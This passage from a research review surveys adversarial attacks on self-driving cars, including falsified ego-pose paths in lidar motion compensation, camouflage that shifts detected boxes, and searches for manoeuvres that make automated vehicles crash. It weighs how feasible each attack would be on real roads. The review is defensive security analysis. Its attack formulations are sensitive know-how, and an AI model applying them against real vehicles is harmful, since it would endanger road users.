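Other attacks change the digital video. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) reports success rates above 95% against two pedestrian trackers when an average of only four frames were changed. In *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), Wu, Chan and colleagues altered every frame of simulated driving videos so that the detector reported many objects that did not exist. With the detector YOLOv3, the HOTA tracking scores of four trackers fell from 53–56 to 15–17. This is compatible with the findings of Jia and colleagues, who had a different goal of removing one particular car from the tracker's output with limited changes. Both attacks require the attacker to be able to alter the victim's video, which someone walking past a car cannot do.

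Attacks that shift boxes may also depend on a tracker's settings. *BankTweak*, which proposes an attack on appearance matching, reports that adjusting the distance parameters used in association easily counters earlier attacks that manipulate positions. Those earlier attacks altered images, and Wang and colleagues ran their trackers with default settings. It is therefore unclear whether the same adjustment would stop a transfer caused by real movement.

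## Can a car misread others because of its own motion?

A self-driving car measures other road users while it is moving, so an error in its estimate of its own path can make it misjudge their position or speed, even when everyone is driving normally. In the attacks on predictors and trackers, the attacker physically follows a path. An attacker can instead falsify the car's estimate of its own path, or exploit how the car's view of a patterned vehicle changes as the car moves.

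### Correcting a lidar scan for the car's movement

A spinning lidar typically takes 0.05 or 0.1 seconds to make one full turn, called a sweep. The car moves during that time, so the lidar measures the first and last points of a sweep from different positions. Before the detector runs, the software corrects for this with motion compensation, which shifts all the points to where the lidar would have measured them at one common moment.

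Vizzo, Guadagnino and colleagues (2022), in *KISS-ICP*, give a simple version. If the lidar measures a point $p$ at a time $s$ after the sweep began, the corrected point is

$$p^* = R(s\omega)\,p + s\,v,$$

where $v$ is the car's velocity, $\omega$ its turning rate, and $R(s\omega)$ a rotation by the angle it has turned since the start of the sweep. Suppose the car drives straight at 15 m/s and measures a lamp post 20 m ahead at the end of a 0.1-second sweep. From where the car was at the start, the post is 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.5 m away. If the software believes the speed is 16 m/s, it places the post at 21.6 m. A speed error of 1 m/s therefore displaces points by up to 0.1 m. An error in the turning rate matters more at a distance: one degree per second displaces a point 50 m away by up to 9 cm.

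A steady error hardly changes the shape of a vehicle in the scan. The lidar takes less than 3 milliseconds to sweep across a car that fills 10 degrees of its view, and a speed error of 1 m/s shifts the points by less than 3 mm in that time. Instead, the software puts the whole car slightly in the wrong place. The error has to change much faster to distort the car's outline.

The software can estimate $v$ and $\omega$ from satellite positions, motion sensors, wheel rotation or the lidar scans. KISS-ICP uses only the scans and assumes that the car keeps the velocity it had during the previous sweep. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the assumed speed is 0.8 m/s too high, which displaces points by up to 8 cm, so small errors occur even without an attacker.

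Motion compensation also doesn't correct for the movement of other road users. *SMORE* (2024) reports that distortion from moving objects remains in essentially all driving datasets. An oncoming car at 15 m/s travels up to 1.5 m during a sweep, so its points show where it was when the laser passed over it, which may not be where it was at the common moment used for compensation.

### Attacking the estimated path

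Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, turned this dependence into an attack called FLAT. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who designed DTP-Attack.) A lidar delivers each sweep as a series of packets, each covering a narrow sector. If $P_n$ contains the points in packet $n$, and $T_n$ is the transformation that the software calculates from the car's estimated position and orientation at that moment, the corrected sweep is

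$$P = f(T) = [\,T_0P_0;\; T_1P_1;\; \dots;\; T_{N-1}P_{N-1}\,].$$

The semicolons mean that the software joins the corrected packets into one list. Every point in this list changes smoothly with the estimated path, so the sweep is a differentiable function of that path. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore calculate how a small change in the estimated path would affect the detector's output.

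FLAT uses projected gradient descent to find the change that harms detection most. It divides a sweep into 100 packets and changes the car's estimated position by up to 10 cm for each one. It can also add up to 0.01 to each entry of the rotation matrix, which shifts a point that is 30 m straight ahead of the car by up to 30 cm along each axis. A real orientation error can only turn the scene, but changing the entries separately can also stretch it.

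The victim car drives its normal path and its lidar measures true distances, but its estimate of that path is false. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could falsify the estimate with fake satellite signals. These could also affect the car's estimated orientation, because some systems use satellite data to correct their gyroscopes.

Independent changes to each packet would require an absurd path. To jump from 10 cm on one side to 10 cm on the other between packets that are 5 milliseconds apart, a car would have to move at 40 m/s. FLAT therefore has a smooth version, in which the false shift in each of three directions follows a cubic polynomial:

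$$\tilde t(n) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n + \beta_2 n^2 + \beta_3 n^3.$$

The attack then has to choose only 12 numbers instead of 300.

The 5-millisecond gap comes from another simplification. The lidar in nuScenes completes a sweep in 0.05 seconds, but the recordings have labelled objects only every half second, so the experiment treats each sweep as if it lasted half a second. An error that moves smoothly from 10 cm behind the car to 10 cm ahead requires a false speed of 0.4 m/s over half a second, but 4 m/s over a real sweep, which is much easier to notice.

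### How much detection suffered

Li and colleagues computed the false paths for PointRCNN, a detector that works directly on lidar points, and then tried them on PointPillar++, which first sorts the points into a grid. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100. The PointRCNN scores are for cars in the easiest category, and a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box (IoU) is at least 0.7. The PointPillar++ scores use the distance between box centres instead, so the columns are not comparable.

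| Change to the estimated path | PointRCNN, easy cars | PointPillar++, ten object types | PointPillar++, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 35.4 | 66.9 |
| Random shifts | 17.0 | – | – |
| Random shifts and rotations | 5.7 | – | – |
| Computed shifts | 11.7 | 20.6 | 26.9 |
| Computed shifts, smooth version | 12.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| Computed rotations | 2.4 | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| Computed shifts and rotations | 0.2 | 14.8 | 18.6 |

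Random shifts caused about 85% as much damage as the computed shifts. The comparison slightly favours the random shifts, because about a third of them exceeded the 10 cm limit. Even so, PointRCNN clearly performs badly on any sweep whose packets do not line up, and computing the path adds relatively little to the damage.

This also makes the transfer results harder to interpret. PointPillar++ lost up to 58% of its score, but without a random baseline for this detector, it is unclear whether the paths exploited a shared weakness or just scrambled the points enough to degrade any detector's results. The smooth and packet-by-packet shifts also gave results within 0.2 points of each other for all ten object types, although a smooth shift should distort vehicles far less. Part of the loss may therefore come from something common to both tests, such as how the researchers prepared the sweeps. A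 control run that used the same steps with the true path would show whether it does.

Errors in the estimated path can also ruin detection without an attacker. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the ego pose used for motion compensation. On nuScenes, the score of the lidar detector CenterPoint fell from 59.3 to 11.0. Cameras helped some detectors more than others. FUTR3D and TransFusion both combine cameras with lidar, but FUTR3D fell from 64.2 to 31.9 and TransFusion from 66.4 to 9.0. However, even the mildest of the five levels of orientation noise was about twice FLAT's limit, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of small errors.

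### Could an attacker falsify the path precisely enough?

Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of sensor attacks, doubt that FLAT is feasible because it calculates the false path from the victim's own lidar data, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Timing is also a problem, because the false positions have to reach the victim while the lidar is still recording the sweep, but the attack needs the complete sweep to calculate them. Li and colleagues argue that a false path calculated for one sweep fits the format of any other, but it may not mislead the detector when reused.

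Random shifts also did damage, which weakens this objection somewhat, because an attacker could cause random errors without lidar data. But those errors changed with every packet, 200 times per second even on the experiment's slowed-down timescale. An attacker would struggle to change satellite positioning errors that quickly, especially in a system that smooths its estimates with other sensors.

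FLAT also needs control to within centimetres, while satellite spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, according to the survey. Li and colleagues studied small shifts because they expect a car that combines several sensors to notice false shifts of a metre or more. They tested the attack by editing recorded paths, without transmitting false signals. FLAT is therefore good evidence that detectors depend on accurate motion compensation, but weak evidence that an outsider could exploit this on the road.

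### When every other vehicle seems to move

An error in the ego pose can also corrupt the motion of others without distorting a single sweep. Many systems convert lidar positions to map coordinates before they track objects. If the victim's estimated position is off by $e_t$ at time $t$, every other object's position is off by the same amount, and its apparent velocity becomes

$$\tilde v = v + \frac{e_t - e_{t-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

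A changing error therefore adds the same false motion to everything in view. If the error grows from zero to 0.3 m within half a second, every vehicle seems to gain 0.6 m/s of sideways speed. A constant-velocity forecast three seconds ahead is then shifted by 2.1 m, just as it would be if the other driver had really moved over by 0.3 m in that time. The planner also places the victim 0.3 m too far to the same side, so 0.3 m of the shift cancels when it compares the two paths, leaving 1.8 m, or about half a lane width.

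Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a nuScenes recording, using BEVFusion to detect objects, AB3DMOT to track them and Trajectron++ to forecast their paths. They added an error of less than 1 m to the ego pose before detection and tracking. In the case they present, the forecast then wrongly showed another car accelerating towards the victim. Such an attack would need no vehicle or object near the victim, so an attacker could carry it out remotely.

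This is only one case. The researchers inserted the error directly into the data, without spoofing a signal, and did not report how a planner responded. They attribute the effect to "a certain perturbation", so a random error of the same size might not have caused it.

In *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Joint Localization, Perception, and Prediction* (2021), Phillips, Martinez and colleagues found that another system tolerated random pose errors well. Errors of up to 25 cm or half a degree barely affected detection or five-second forecasts. Position errors of up to 80 cm increased the forecast error by only about 5 cm, and rotation errors of up to three degrees increased it by about 30 cm.

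The two results are compatible because the systems use the ego pose differently. The network that Phillips and colleagues tested processes lidar scans in the vehicle's own coordinates. A pose error misaligns the map with the scan but does not add false motion to other vehicles. The error can still mislead the planner about the road. In one replayed scene, an error of 10 cm and 1.5 degrees sent the self-driving car into the oncoming lane, where it hit a vehicle initially hidden from view.

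### A fixed pattern that looks like motion

The victim's movement also changes what its cameras record. As the victim passes a parked vehicle, they record first the rear, then more and more of the side. Ju and colleagues designed their camouflage to use this change of angle, so that the detected box drifts sideways as if the parked vehicle were cutting in.

The attack first searches for the false movement that would disturb the victim's planner most, defined by a direction and a step size $\bar s$. It then adjusts the pattern $\delta$ to produce that movement. If $d_k$ is how far the box's centre has moved in the chosen direction in frame $k$, the aim is

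$$\max_\delta\; \sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{2}(d_{k+1}-d_k-\bar s)^2.$$

The first sum rewards a large shift, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises uneven steps. Further terms preserve the box's size, heading and confidence score so that the vehicle remains a credible object. Others keep the colours printable. The pattern covers the bodywork but not the windows, tyres or mirrors.

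Against BEVDet, a camera-based detector, the average shifts for SUVs were 0.18, 0.37 and 0.70 m. If the frames are half a second apart, as labelled frames in nuScenes are, the change from 0.37 to 0.70 m gives an apparent sideways speed of 0.66 m/s. A 0.70 m shift is less than half a car's width, but a constant-velocity forecast would extend it to about 2.7 m three seconds later.

Ju and colleagues ran the full test on 220 scenes from nuScenes, digitally rendering the pattern onto recorded vehicles. They counted an attack as successful if the victim's planner braked at 3 m/s² or more, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Their highest success rate, 87.5%, represents seven of eight scenes in which a van ahead and to the right travelled in the same direction as the victim. They had optimised the pattern on those eight scenes, so the figure does not show how well the pattern would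 work in other scenes.

The results for SUVs and saloon cars are more informative because the researchers tested those patterns on scenes they had not used to design them. Hard braking occurred in an average of 55.3% of cases with one combination of tracker, predictor and planner, and 62.2% with another. The highest rate for any detector was 66.7%.

Some of this braking may have other causes. When the researchers removed the term that rewards a large shift, the box moved by only 12 cm in the last frame, but the planners still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases. A comparison with braking in the same scenes without camouflage would make the pattern's effect clearer.

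The change in viewing angle seems to matter. When the angle was not required to change enough during the scene, the final shift fell from 0.68 to 0.48 m, and hard braking became less common with both planners. A vehicle that keeps pace with the victim shows it nearly the same side throughout, so the angle changes too little for the pattern to have much effect.

The paper describes a parked vehicle that makes passing cars brake, but in its test scenes the patterned vehicle was travelling in either the same direction as the victim or the opposite one, so the camouflage distorted real motion. Making a parked vehicle appear to move may be harder in some systems because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, Apollo may not forecast a path for an object that is moving too slowly.

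The attacker also needs full knowledge of the victim's detector. Patterns designed for one detector moved the box by at most 0.13 m in the final frame when tested on another. They transferred better between vehicle types, moving the box by about 0.35 m in the final frame when the researchers applied an SUV's pattern to a saloon car or vice versa.

### What is real, what is false and what gives it away

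The table compares these errors with those from an adversarial trajectory.

| Cause of the error | What is real | What the software gets wrong | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial trajectory | The attacker's movement | Another road user's future path or identity | The road users' later movement, or appearance if two labels have switched |
| False path within a lidar sweep | The victim's normal driving and the measured distances | Where the points belong | An independent estimate of the victim's speed and turning rate |
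| Ego pose error that changes between frames | The movement of all road users | The motion of everything in view | Parked cars and buildings that seem to move together |
| Camouflage | The victim's changing view of the vehicle | The position of one vehicle | Lidar or radar |

A car has several ways to check its own path. According to *Correcting Motion Distortion for LIDAR HD-Map Localization* (2023), velocity estimates from lidar data are often accurate to better than 1 cm/s, so a false path that adds 1 m/s should stand out. But an attacker can also target the lidar. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues used external lasers to add false points to the scans, which made a lidar-based position estimate drift even in surroundings with many landmarks. Their defence detected the attack and reduced the drift by comparing the estimate with inertial dead reckoning, which calculates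 the car's movement from its motion sensors.

Camouflage does not affect the victim's estimate of its own path, so these checks would not detect it. Lidar or radar could expose the false position, although Ju and colleagues note that systems combining several sensors also have weaknesses.

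## Are dangerous manoeuvres always a failure of perception?

No, a self-driving car can correctly locate every road user and forecast their movements, and still brake too late. Attacks on predictors and trackers cannot reveal this kind of fault, because the researchers choose a component in advance and look for paths that mislead it. Other researchers test the complete vehicle, searching for manoeuvres that make the car break a safety rule, whichever component is at fault. These tests can uncover faults that nobody thought to look for, but they do not identify the component that failed.

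### Searching for a broken safety rule

Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, built a search tool called Acero. They derived seven rules for self-driving cars, which they call missions, from standards set by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Two rules require the car to stay in its lane and keep out of areas such as pavements. The other five require it to react in time to other road users and obstacles.

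They express each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time. The rule for following another car is

$$\square\,(\text{TTC} > \tau), \qquad \text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}},$$

where the square means "always". TTC, the time to collision, is how long the two cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. The threshold $\tau$ is the time the victim needs to stop under full braking, plus a driver's reaction time.

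The victim either keeps or breaks such a rule, so checking the rule alone doesn't reveal which failed attacks came closest to succeeding. Acero therefore guides its search with a robustness score, which is $\text{TTC}-\tau$ for the five collision rules and the distance to the forbidden area for the other two. Suppose the victim drives at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and $\tau$ is 4 s. The TTC is 6 s, so the score is 2 s. If the car ahead were driving at 5 m/s, the TTC would be 3 s and the score −1 s, which counts as a violation even though the cars haven't crashed.

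The search runs in the CARLA simulator. Acero divides the area that the attacker's car can reach next into a grid, tries a command for each cell and rewinds the scene after each try. It then carries out the command that lowered the score most. At the next step, it tries only cells in the direction that lowered the score before. To rewind, it restarts the scene and repeats all earlier commands, because the driving software would otherwise keep camera frames from the discarded attempt.

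Without further limits, the easiest attack would be to ram the victim. Acero therefore rejects commands that make the attacker crash, follow another car too closely, change lanes too close to one, ignore traffic signals or drive on the wrong side of the road. The attacker also never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and never uses more than 60% of the maximum throttle, brake or steering. These rules are meant to keep the attacker unhurt and with little legal responsibility. But they cover only a few traffic laws, so a manoeuvre that satisfies them could still count as careless driving.

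Song and colleagues tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars. They ran 1,000 tests per rule, half of them with extra traffic and varied weather. Their testing tool, Acero, found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware. In 73.3% of these 341 attacks, the attacked car hit a third-party vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or a static object. The rest made openpilot leave its lane without hitting anything.

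The table gives the number of attacks for each rule. The last three columns give the causes the researchers identified after grouping attacks with similar paths into 28 clusters.

| Rule | System | Attacks in 1,000 tests | Clusters: blocked view | Clusters: perception error | Clusters: planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 101 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 118 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
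| Keep out of forbidden areas | Autoware | 0 | – | – | – |
| React to static obstacles | Autoware | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| React to vehicles cutting in | Autoware | 57 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| React to oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| React to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 29 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To test whether the robustness score helped, the researchers also had the attacker choose commands without it, which produced 16 violations in 700 tests. They report this rate as 1.4% and conclude that the attacker finds 3.5 times as many violations with the score. But 16 out of 700 is 2.3%, which would make the advantage about twofold.

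The attacks are also sensitive to small changes. When the researchers replayed one attack from each cluster with random errors of up to 5% in every command, only about a quarter of the replays succeeded. The simulated victims had no automatic emergency braking, which might have prevented some of the collisions.

### What caused the violations

Four of the researchers read the driving logs and attributed 13 clusters to a blocked view, 10 to perception errors and 5 to planning errors. Each cluster is a type of manoeuvre, so these figures do not show what share of the 341 attacks each cause explains.

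In one blocked-view attack, openpilot follows the attacker towards a bend. The attacker brakes, hides the bend from the camera for about a second and then turns away. Openpilot drives straight on into a concrete wall. Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have remembered the bend or slowed down, whereas openpilot uses only a limited number of past camera frames.

The researchers' "perception" category includes misclassified objects, lost tracks and wrong forecasts, so it does not separate tracking from prediction. In one case, Autoware approaches a stopped police car. The attacker begins to cut in, steers back and then passes the police car. They say Autoware then assigned the attacker's predicted turn to the police car, expected it to move away and did not brake. This resembles an ID transfer, though they attribute it to the prediction module. Autoware stopped when they removed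 the attacker, which shows that the manoeuvre caused the crash but not which component failed.

The evidence is better for one of the planning errors. Autoware failed to slow down because a setting called `deceleration_range` was zero, which switched off part of its braking logic. When the researchers changed the setting to 3 and repeated the manoeuvre, Autoware avoided the crash.

They found no planning errors in openpilot, but this may reflect how openpilot works. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, describe it as a single model that turns sensor data directly into control commands. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who designed AdvTraj.) If that is right, openpilot has no separate planner in which to find errors.

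### Crashes that involve no perception

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, studied four cars driving in a line along a straight road in CARLA, with the attacker in front. The three cars behind use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. While following, each of them calculates its acceleration as

$$a = K_p\,(g - g^*) + K_v\,(v_{\text{front}} - v),$$

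where $g$ is the distance to the car ahead, $g^*$ the set distance, $v_{\text{front}}$ and $v$ the two cars' speeds, and $K_p$ and $K_v$ constants. The formula uses distances and speeds directly, without a detector, tracker or predictor, so the crashes must come from the control method or its settings.

The attacker wants two of the cars behind to crash into each other without being hit itself. With the attacker as car 0 and $d_{ij}$ as the distance between cars $i$ and $j$, the goal is

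$$F\,(d_{12}\le d_{\text{safe}} \;\text{or}\; d_{23}\le d_{\text{safe}})\ \text{ and }\ G\,(d_{01}>d_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "always".

The attack sets a level of throttle or braking every six seconds and joins the levels with a smooth curve. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared two ways of choosing these levels, with 100 simulations per combination of speed and distance. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model built from earlier simulations guides the next attempt. The cross-entropy method draws attempts from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards the attempts that came closest to success.

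Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 successful attacks starting with the cars at rest and 1,840 starting at cruising speed, while the cross-entropy method found 369 and 869. These counts don't measure how often crashes happen in ordinary traffic, because the search concentrates on manoeuvres that work. In many of the successful attacks, the attacking car accelerates away, so the cars behind speed up to close the gap, and it then brakes hard.

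Each car responds only to the one directly ahead, and the formula increases braking only as the distance shrinks or the speed difference grows. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and brake equally hard, but the second starts braking 0.35 seconds later, it stops 7 m closer to the first, so they touch if they started 7 m apart.

Most crashes occurred at set distances of 7 to 9 m, and the attacker had least success at 11 m or more. In tests with simpler attacks, very short distances often ended with the second car hitting the attacker, which counts as a failed attack. At 20 m/s, a car covers 11 m in 0.55 seconds, whereas a common rule of thumb is to leave two seconds, or 40 m. The results show that this controller is unsafe at very short distances, but they do not show that adaptive cruise control fails at ordinary ones.

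### How hard is it to find a failure?

The number of crashes a search finds depends on how long it runs and how good it is. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes judging a protection by how hard it is to defeat. Its test case concerns a planner's decision to stop, but the attack works through perception, by altering a stop sign's pattern, height and angles so that the camera's object detector misses it.

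The tested protection compares two object detectors and uses satellite positioning and a map to check where stop signs should be. When it suspects an attack, it alerts the driver and ends automated driving. In 150 steps, Bayesian optimisation found no altered sign that defeated this protection. For some signs, the protected system scored no better than one that never raises an alert, so a fixed set of tests could have hidden the difference between the two systems.

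The search chose each sign on the basis of earlier results, so the 150 attempts cannot be treated as independent random samples. If they could, they would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of possible signs defeat the protection. Molina-Markham and colleagues left for future work the question of how thoroughly a search covers the possibilities. They did not test manoeuvres, but the same approach could measure robustness to them.

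### Replaying a manoeuvre with the errors removed

A simulator knows where every road user really is and, if their paths are fixed, where they will go. A tester can use this information to find the component that failed:

1. Replay the manoeuvre several times without changes, to see how reliably the unsafe act occurs.
2. Replay it with perfect tracks, which contain the true position, velocity and ID of every road user the sensors could see. If the unsafe act disappears, the fault lies in detection or tracking.
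3. If it remains, replay the manoeuvre with perfect forecasts as well. If the unsafe act now disappears, the fault lies in prediction. If it still remains, the fault lies in planning or control, or the victim had no way to avoid the danger.

The unchanged replays matter because small differences can make an attack fail, as they did with Acero, so a crash may disappear by chance. The perfect tracks should leave out road users that the sensors could not see, since a blocked view would otherwise be mistaken for a tracking error.

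Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, automated a similar test for Baidu Apollo. They first replace the output of every component except the planner with the truth, since nobody has a perfect planner to substitute. If the victim still breaks the rule, they blame the planner. If the violation disappears, they correct the other components one at a time. The method identified the right component for all eight real software bugs they tested, seven of which were in the planner, and for all the faults they inserted themselves. It assumes that only one component is at fault.

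Wan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fatal crash in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car first detected her 5.2 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each change erased her tracking history, and the car forecast her path wrongly. A replay with perfect tracks could show whether correcting these errors would have prevented the crash, or whether the planner also could not handle someone crossing there.

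### A false lane change and an abrupt cut-in

In the false lane change computed by Zhang and colleagues, the victim's track is already correct. A perfect forecast would give the planner no reason to brake, so the fault lies in prediction rather than perception.

An abrupt cut-in is harder to classify. Suppose the victim is driving at 25 m/s and a car travelling at 20 m/s moves into its lane 10 m ahead. If the victim reacts after half a second, it has to brake at

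$$\frac{(25-20)^2}{2\,(10-5\times 0.5)} \approx 1.7\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which is gentle. If it crashes even with perfect tracks and forecasts, the planner or controller is at fault. But if the other car is 10 m/s slower than the victim and only 5 m ahead, the victim would have to brake at 10 m/s² without any delay. Ordinary tyres usually cannot deliver that.

Perfect forecasts might still prevent this second crash, because the planner would have information about the cut-in before it began. The crash would then count as a prediction failure because the predictor did not foresee another driver's sudden decision. A tester can avoid this by withholding the true forecast until the manoeuvre becomes visible.

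*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to creating scenarios for testing or training planners. The method first computes the attack against a victim that does not react, then looks for a safe response that begins only after the attack has become observable. If such a response exists, a planner that fails in the scenario could have avoided the failure. In one cut-in, for example, the victim can respond safely by braking at 2.8 m/s².

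The table gives the results to expect from the replays.

| Manoeuvre | Perfect tracks | Perfect tracks and forecasts | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID transfer between two pedestrians | Unsafe act disappears | Unsafe act disappears | Tracking |
| False lane change | Unsafe act remains | Unsafe act disappears | Prediction |
| Cut-in with room to brake, but the victim brakes too late despite a correct forecast | Unsafe act remains | Unsafe act remains | Planning or control |
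| Cut-in too close to avoid by braking | Unsafe act remains | May disappear if the forecast reveals the cut-in early | Possibly none |

### Which published results locate the fault?

The MoDitector study comes closest to the full test. Wang and colleagues searched for crashes of Pylot, an open-source driving system, in which only one component made an error. They then reran these crashes with that component's output corrected. Perfect bounding boxes prevented 89.2% of the crashes they attributed to perception, and perfect forecasts prevented 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. In one of the prediction failures, Pylot did not expect another vehicle to cut in. The corrected forecasts came from the recorded future, so they may have prevented some crashes by using information that no predictor could have had.

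The same study examined crashes found by AV-Fuzzer, an older tool that varies the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles. Of 98 crashes, 9 involved errors in perception alone, 17 in prediction alone, 23 in planning alone and 2 in control alone. The other 47 had no single faulty component, usually because several components had errors. The breakdown is based on errors in the last half second before the crash, so it can miss an earlier wrong forecast that led the self-driving car into danger.

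Wrong forecasts do not always cause a crash. When Wang and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.5 m to Pylot's forecasts, 17% of previously safe drives failed. With errors of up to 1 m, 45% did.

One way to test whether planning is at fault is to change the planner and keep perception the same. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD, which combines perception, prediction and planning in one learned model. In simulations based on real drives, UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. A conventional planner using the same perception software completed the route in 31 of those runs, so a better plan could have prevented those crashes. The cause of the other 151 is unknown. When other cars deliberately steered at the self-driving car, the conventional planner did no better than UniAD's.

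The experiments on trajectory predictors deliberately isolate prediction by using recorded positions instead of a tracker's output. AdvTraj's simulations likewise isolate association, but the single test with Apollo does not show whether the ID transfer alone caused the emergency stop. Rerunning that attack with the correct IDs would show whether it did.

Most of Acero's attacks have not been separated in this way. Its attack guides contain everything needed to repeat the manoeuvres, and CARLA can supply the true positions, so researchers could apply the test to Autoware's 15 clusters. For openpilot, they would first need a way to correct what the system perceives or predicts without also replacing its driving decisions.

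## Would these attacks work against a real vehicle in traffic?

These attacks might work in certain situations, but the experiments described so far do not establish whether they would. In most of these experiments, the attacker follows a computed path exactly, and the victim is a recording or a simulated car. On a real road, someone has to drive the path, the victim's sensors measure it imperfectly, and both vehicles react to each other.

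### From a wrong forecast to a physical effect

A wrong forecast does harm only if it changes how the car drives. Zhang and colleagues built their survey of 121 papers around this point. For each attack, they drew a graph that traces an error through the vehicle's software. Each node is an action by the attacker, an error inside the software, or a physical result such as braking or a collision. Each link has a condition, and the attack has a physical effect only if every condition along some route through the graph holds.

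In the false lane change attack, the attacker's driving leads to a wrong forecast, then a wrong plan, and finally hard braking. Qingzhao Zhang, one of the survey's two lead authors, also led the 2022 study that computed this lane change, so the doubts raised in the survey also apply to Zhang's own attack.

Most of these doubts concern precision (how closely the attacker can control the error), continuity (how reliably the error persists from frame to frame) and distance (how far from the victim the error takes effect). The survey rates precision no higher than medium if the attacker cannot control everything that affects accuracy, and continuity no higher than medium if the attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. An error in an object's detected position or track needs high continuity to cause a prediction error, and it must take effect close to the victim to cause braking or a collision.

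The 90% threshold is less strict than it sounds. If each forecast had an independent 90% chance of being wrong in the intended way, six in a row would all be wrong that way only about 53% of the time.

These graphs are a checklist and do not give the probability that an attack succeeds. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% of them rated each aspect of the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty.

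### Can anyone drive the path accurately enough?

Zhang and colleagues consider accurate driving the key challenge for attacks on prediction. With the constant-velocity forecaster, if the attacker's car is 10 cm too far left at every position, the endpoint of a three-second forecast moves by only 10 cm. But if the car is 10 cm too far left at the latest position and 10 cm too far right half a second earlier, the endpoint moves by 1.3 m. Small errors in the timing of a movement can therefore ruin the attack, while a steady offset has almost no effect on it.

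The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues' attack still produced false forecasts when the attacker's path contained small random errors, but most of Acero's manoeuvres failed after small changes to the attacker's commands. Acero's test is more demanding because the attack has to affect the victim's driving as well as its forecast. AdvTraj was much less successful when people imitated the computed patterns by eye.

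A computer could drive the attacking car more accurately than a person, but it would still have to allow for the victim's movements. Lou, Zhu and colleagues object in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) that crafted paths are designed for a victim driving at a certain speed. The victim's speed matters more for the consequences of an attack than for the forecast, which depends mainly on the attacker's own positions. A falsely predicted lane change affects the victim only if the victim is about to reach the same stretch of road.

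### Can the error last, and is it close enough?

In the 2022 tests, far fewer attacks caused a large error when they had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. This result supports a concern raised by Zhang and colleagues, who write in their survey that existing attacks on prediction succeed in isolated frames but have not been analyzed for continuity from frame to frame. Their criticism is slightly too harsh, since the 2022 study and AdvDO both tested several forecasts in a row, and the survey itself cites the three-second result.

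An ID transfer depends less on sustained effort, because the attacker only has to cause one wrong match. The tracker may then keep the labels switched without further interference. If the predictor uses a two-second history, the mixed-up positions can affect its forecasts for the next two seconds. The effect may fade sooner, because many predictors rely mostly on the latest positions.

Distance limits both kinds of attack. Suppose the victim and the attacker are both travelling at 20 m/s. If the attacker seems about to move into the victim's lane 60 m ahead, the victim has a three-second gap and no reason to brake. At 10 m, the gap is half a second, so the victim has to slow down.

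The attacker must stay near the victim, but a successful attack increases the distance between them. If the victim brakes at 3 m/s² and the attacker keeps its speed, the gap grows by 6 m in two seconds. To continue the attack, the attacker would have to slow down too, which would change its planned path.

A system that combines several sensors weakens many other attacks, but it does not expose a crafted path, because the movement is real. Researchers had tested only four of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localization against such a system.

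### What Baidu Apollo does differently

Researchers often connect a published detector, tracker and predictor and treat the result as a self-driving system. Zhang and colleagues point out that real systems contain further steps. Earlier attacks misled a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when the other road user is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo forecasts mainly from lane information. It also smooths each track before forecasting, and may make no forecast for an object that moves too slowly. Autoware also chooses between algorithms according to the situation.

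The attacker has to be close to the victim anyway, so the more important restriction is that there must be no lane markings. Apollo would rely on lane information for a car that wobbles within a marked lane, so attacks on the neural predictor would matter mainly in places such as unmarked junctions and car parks.

A self-driving car cannot predict from lane information alone whether a neighbouring car will stay in its lane or leave it. The survey reports no test of crafted paths against Apollo's lane-based forecasts, so those forecasts may have their own weaknesses.

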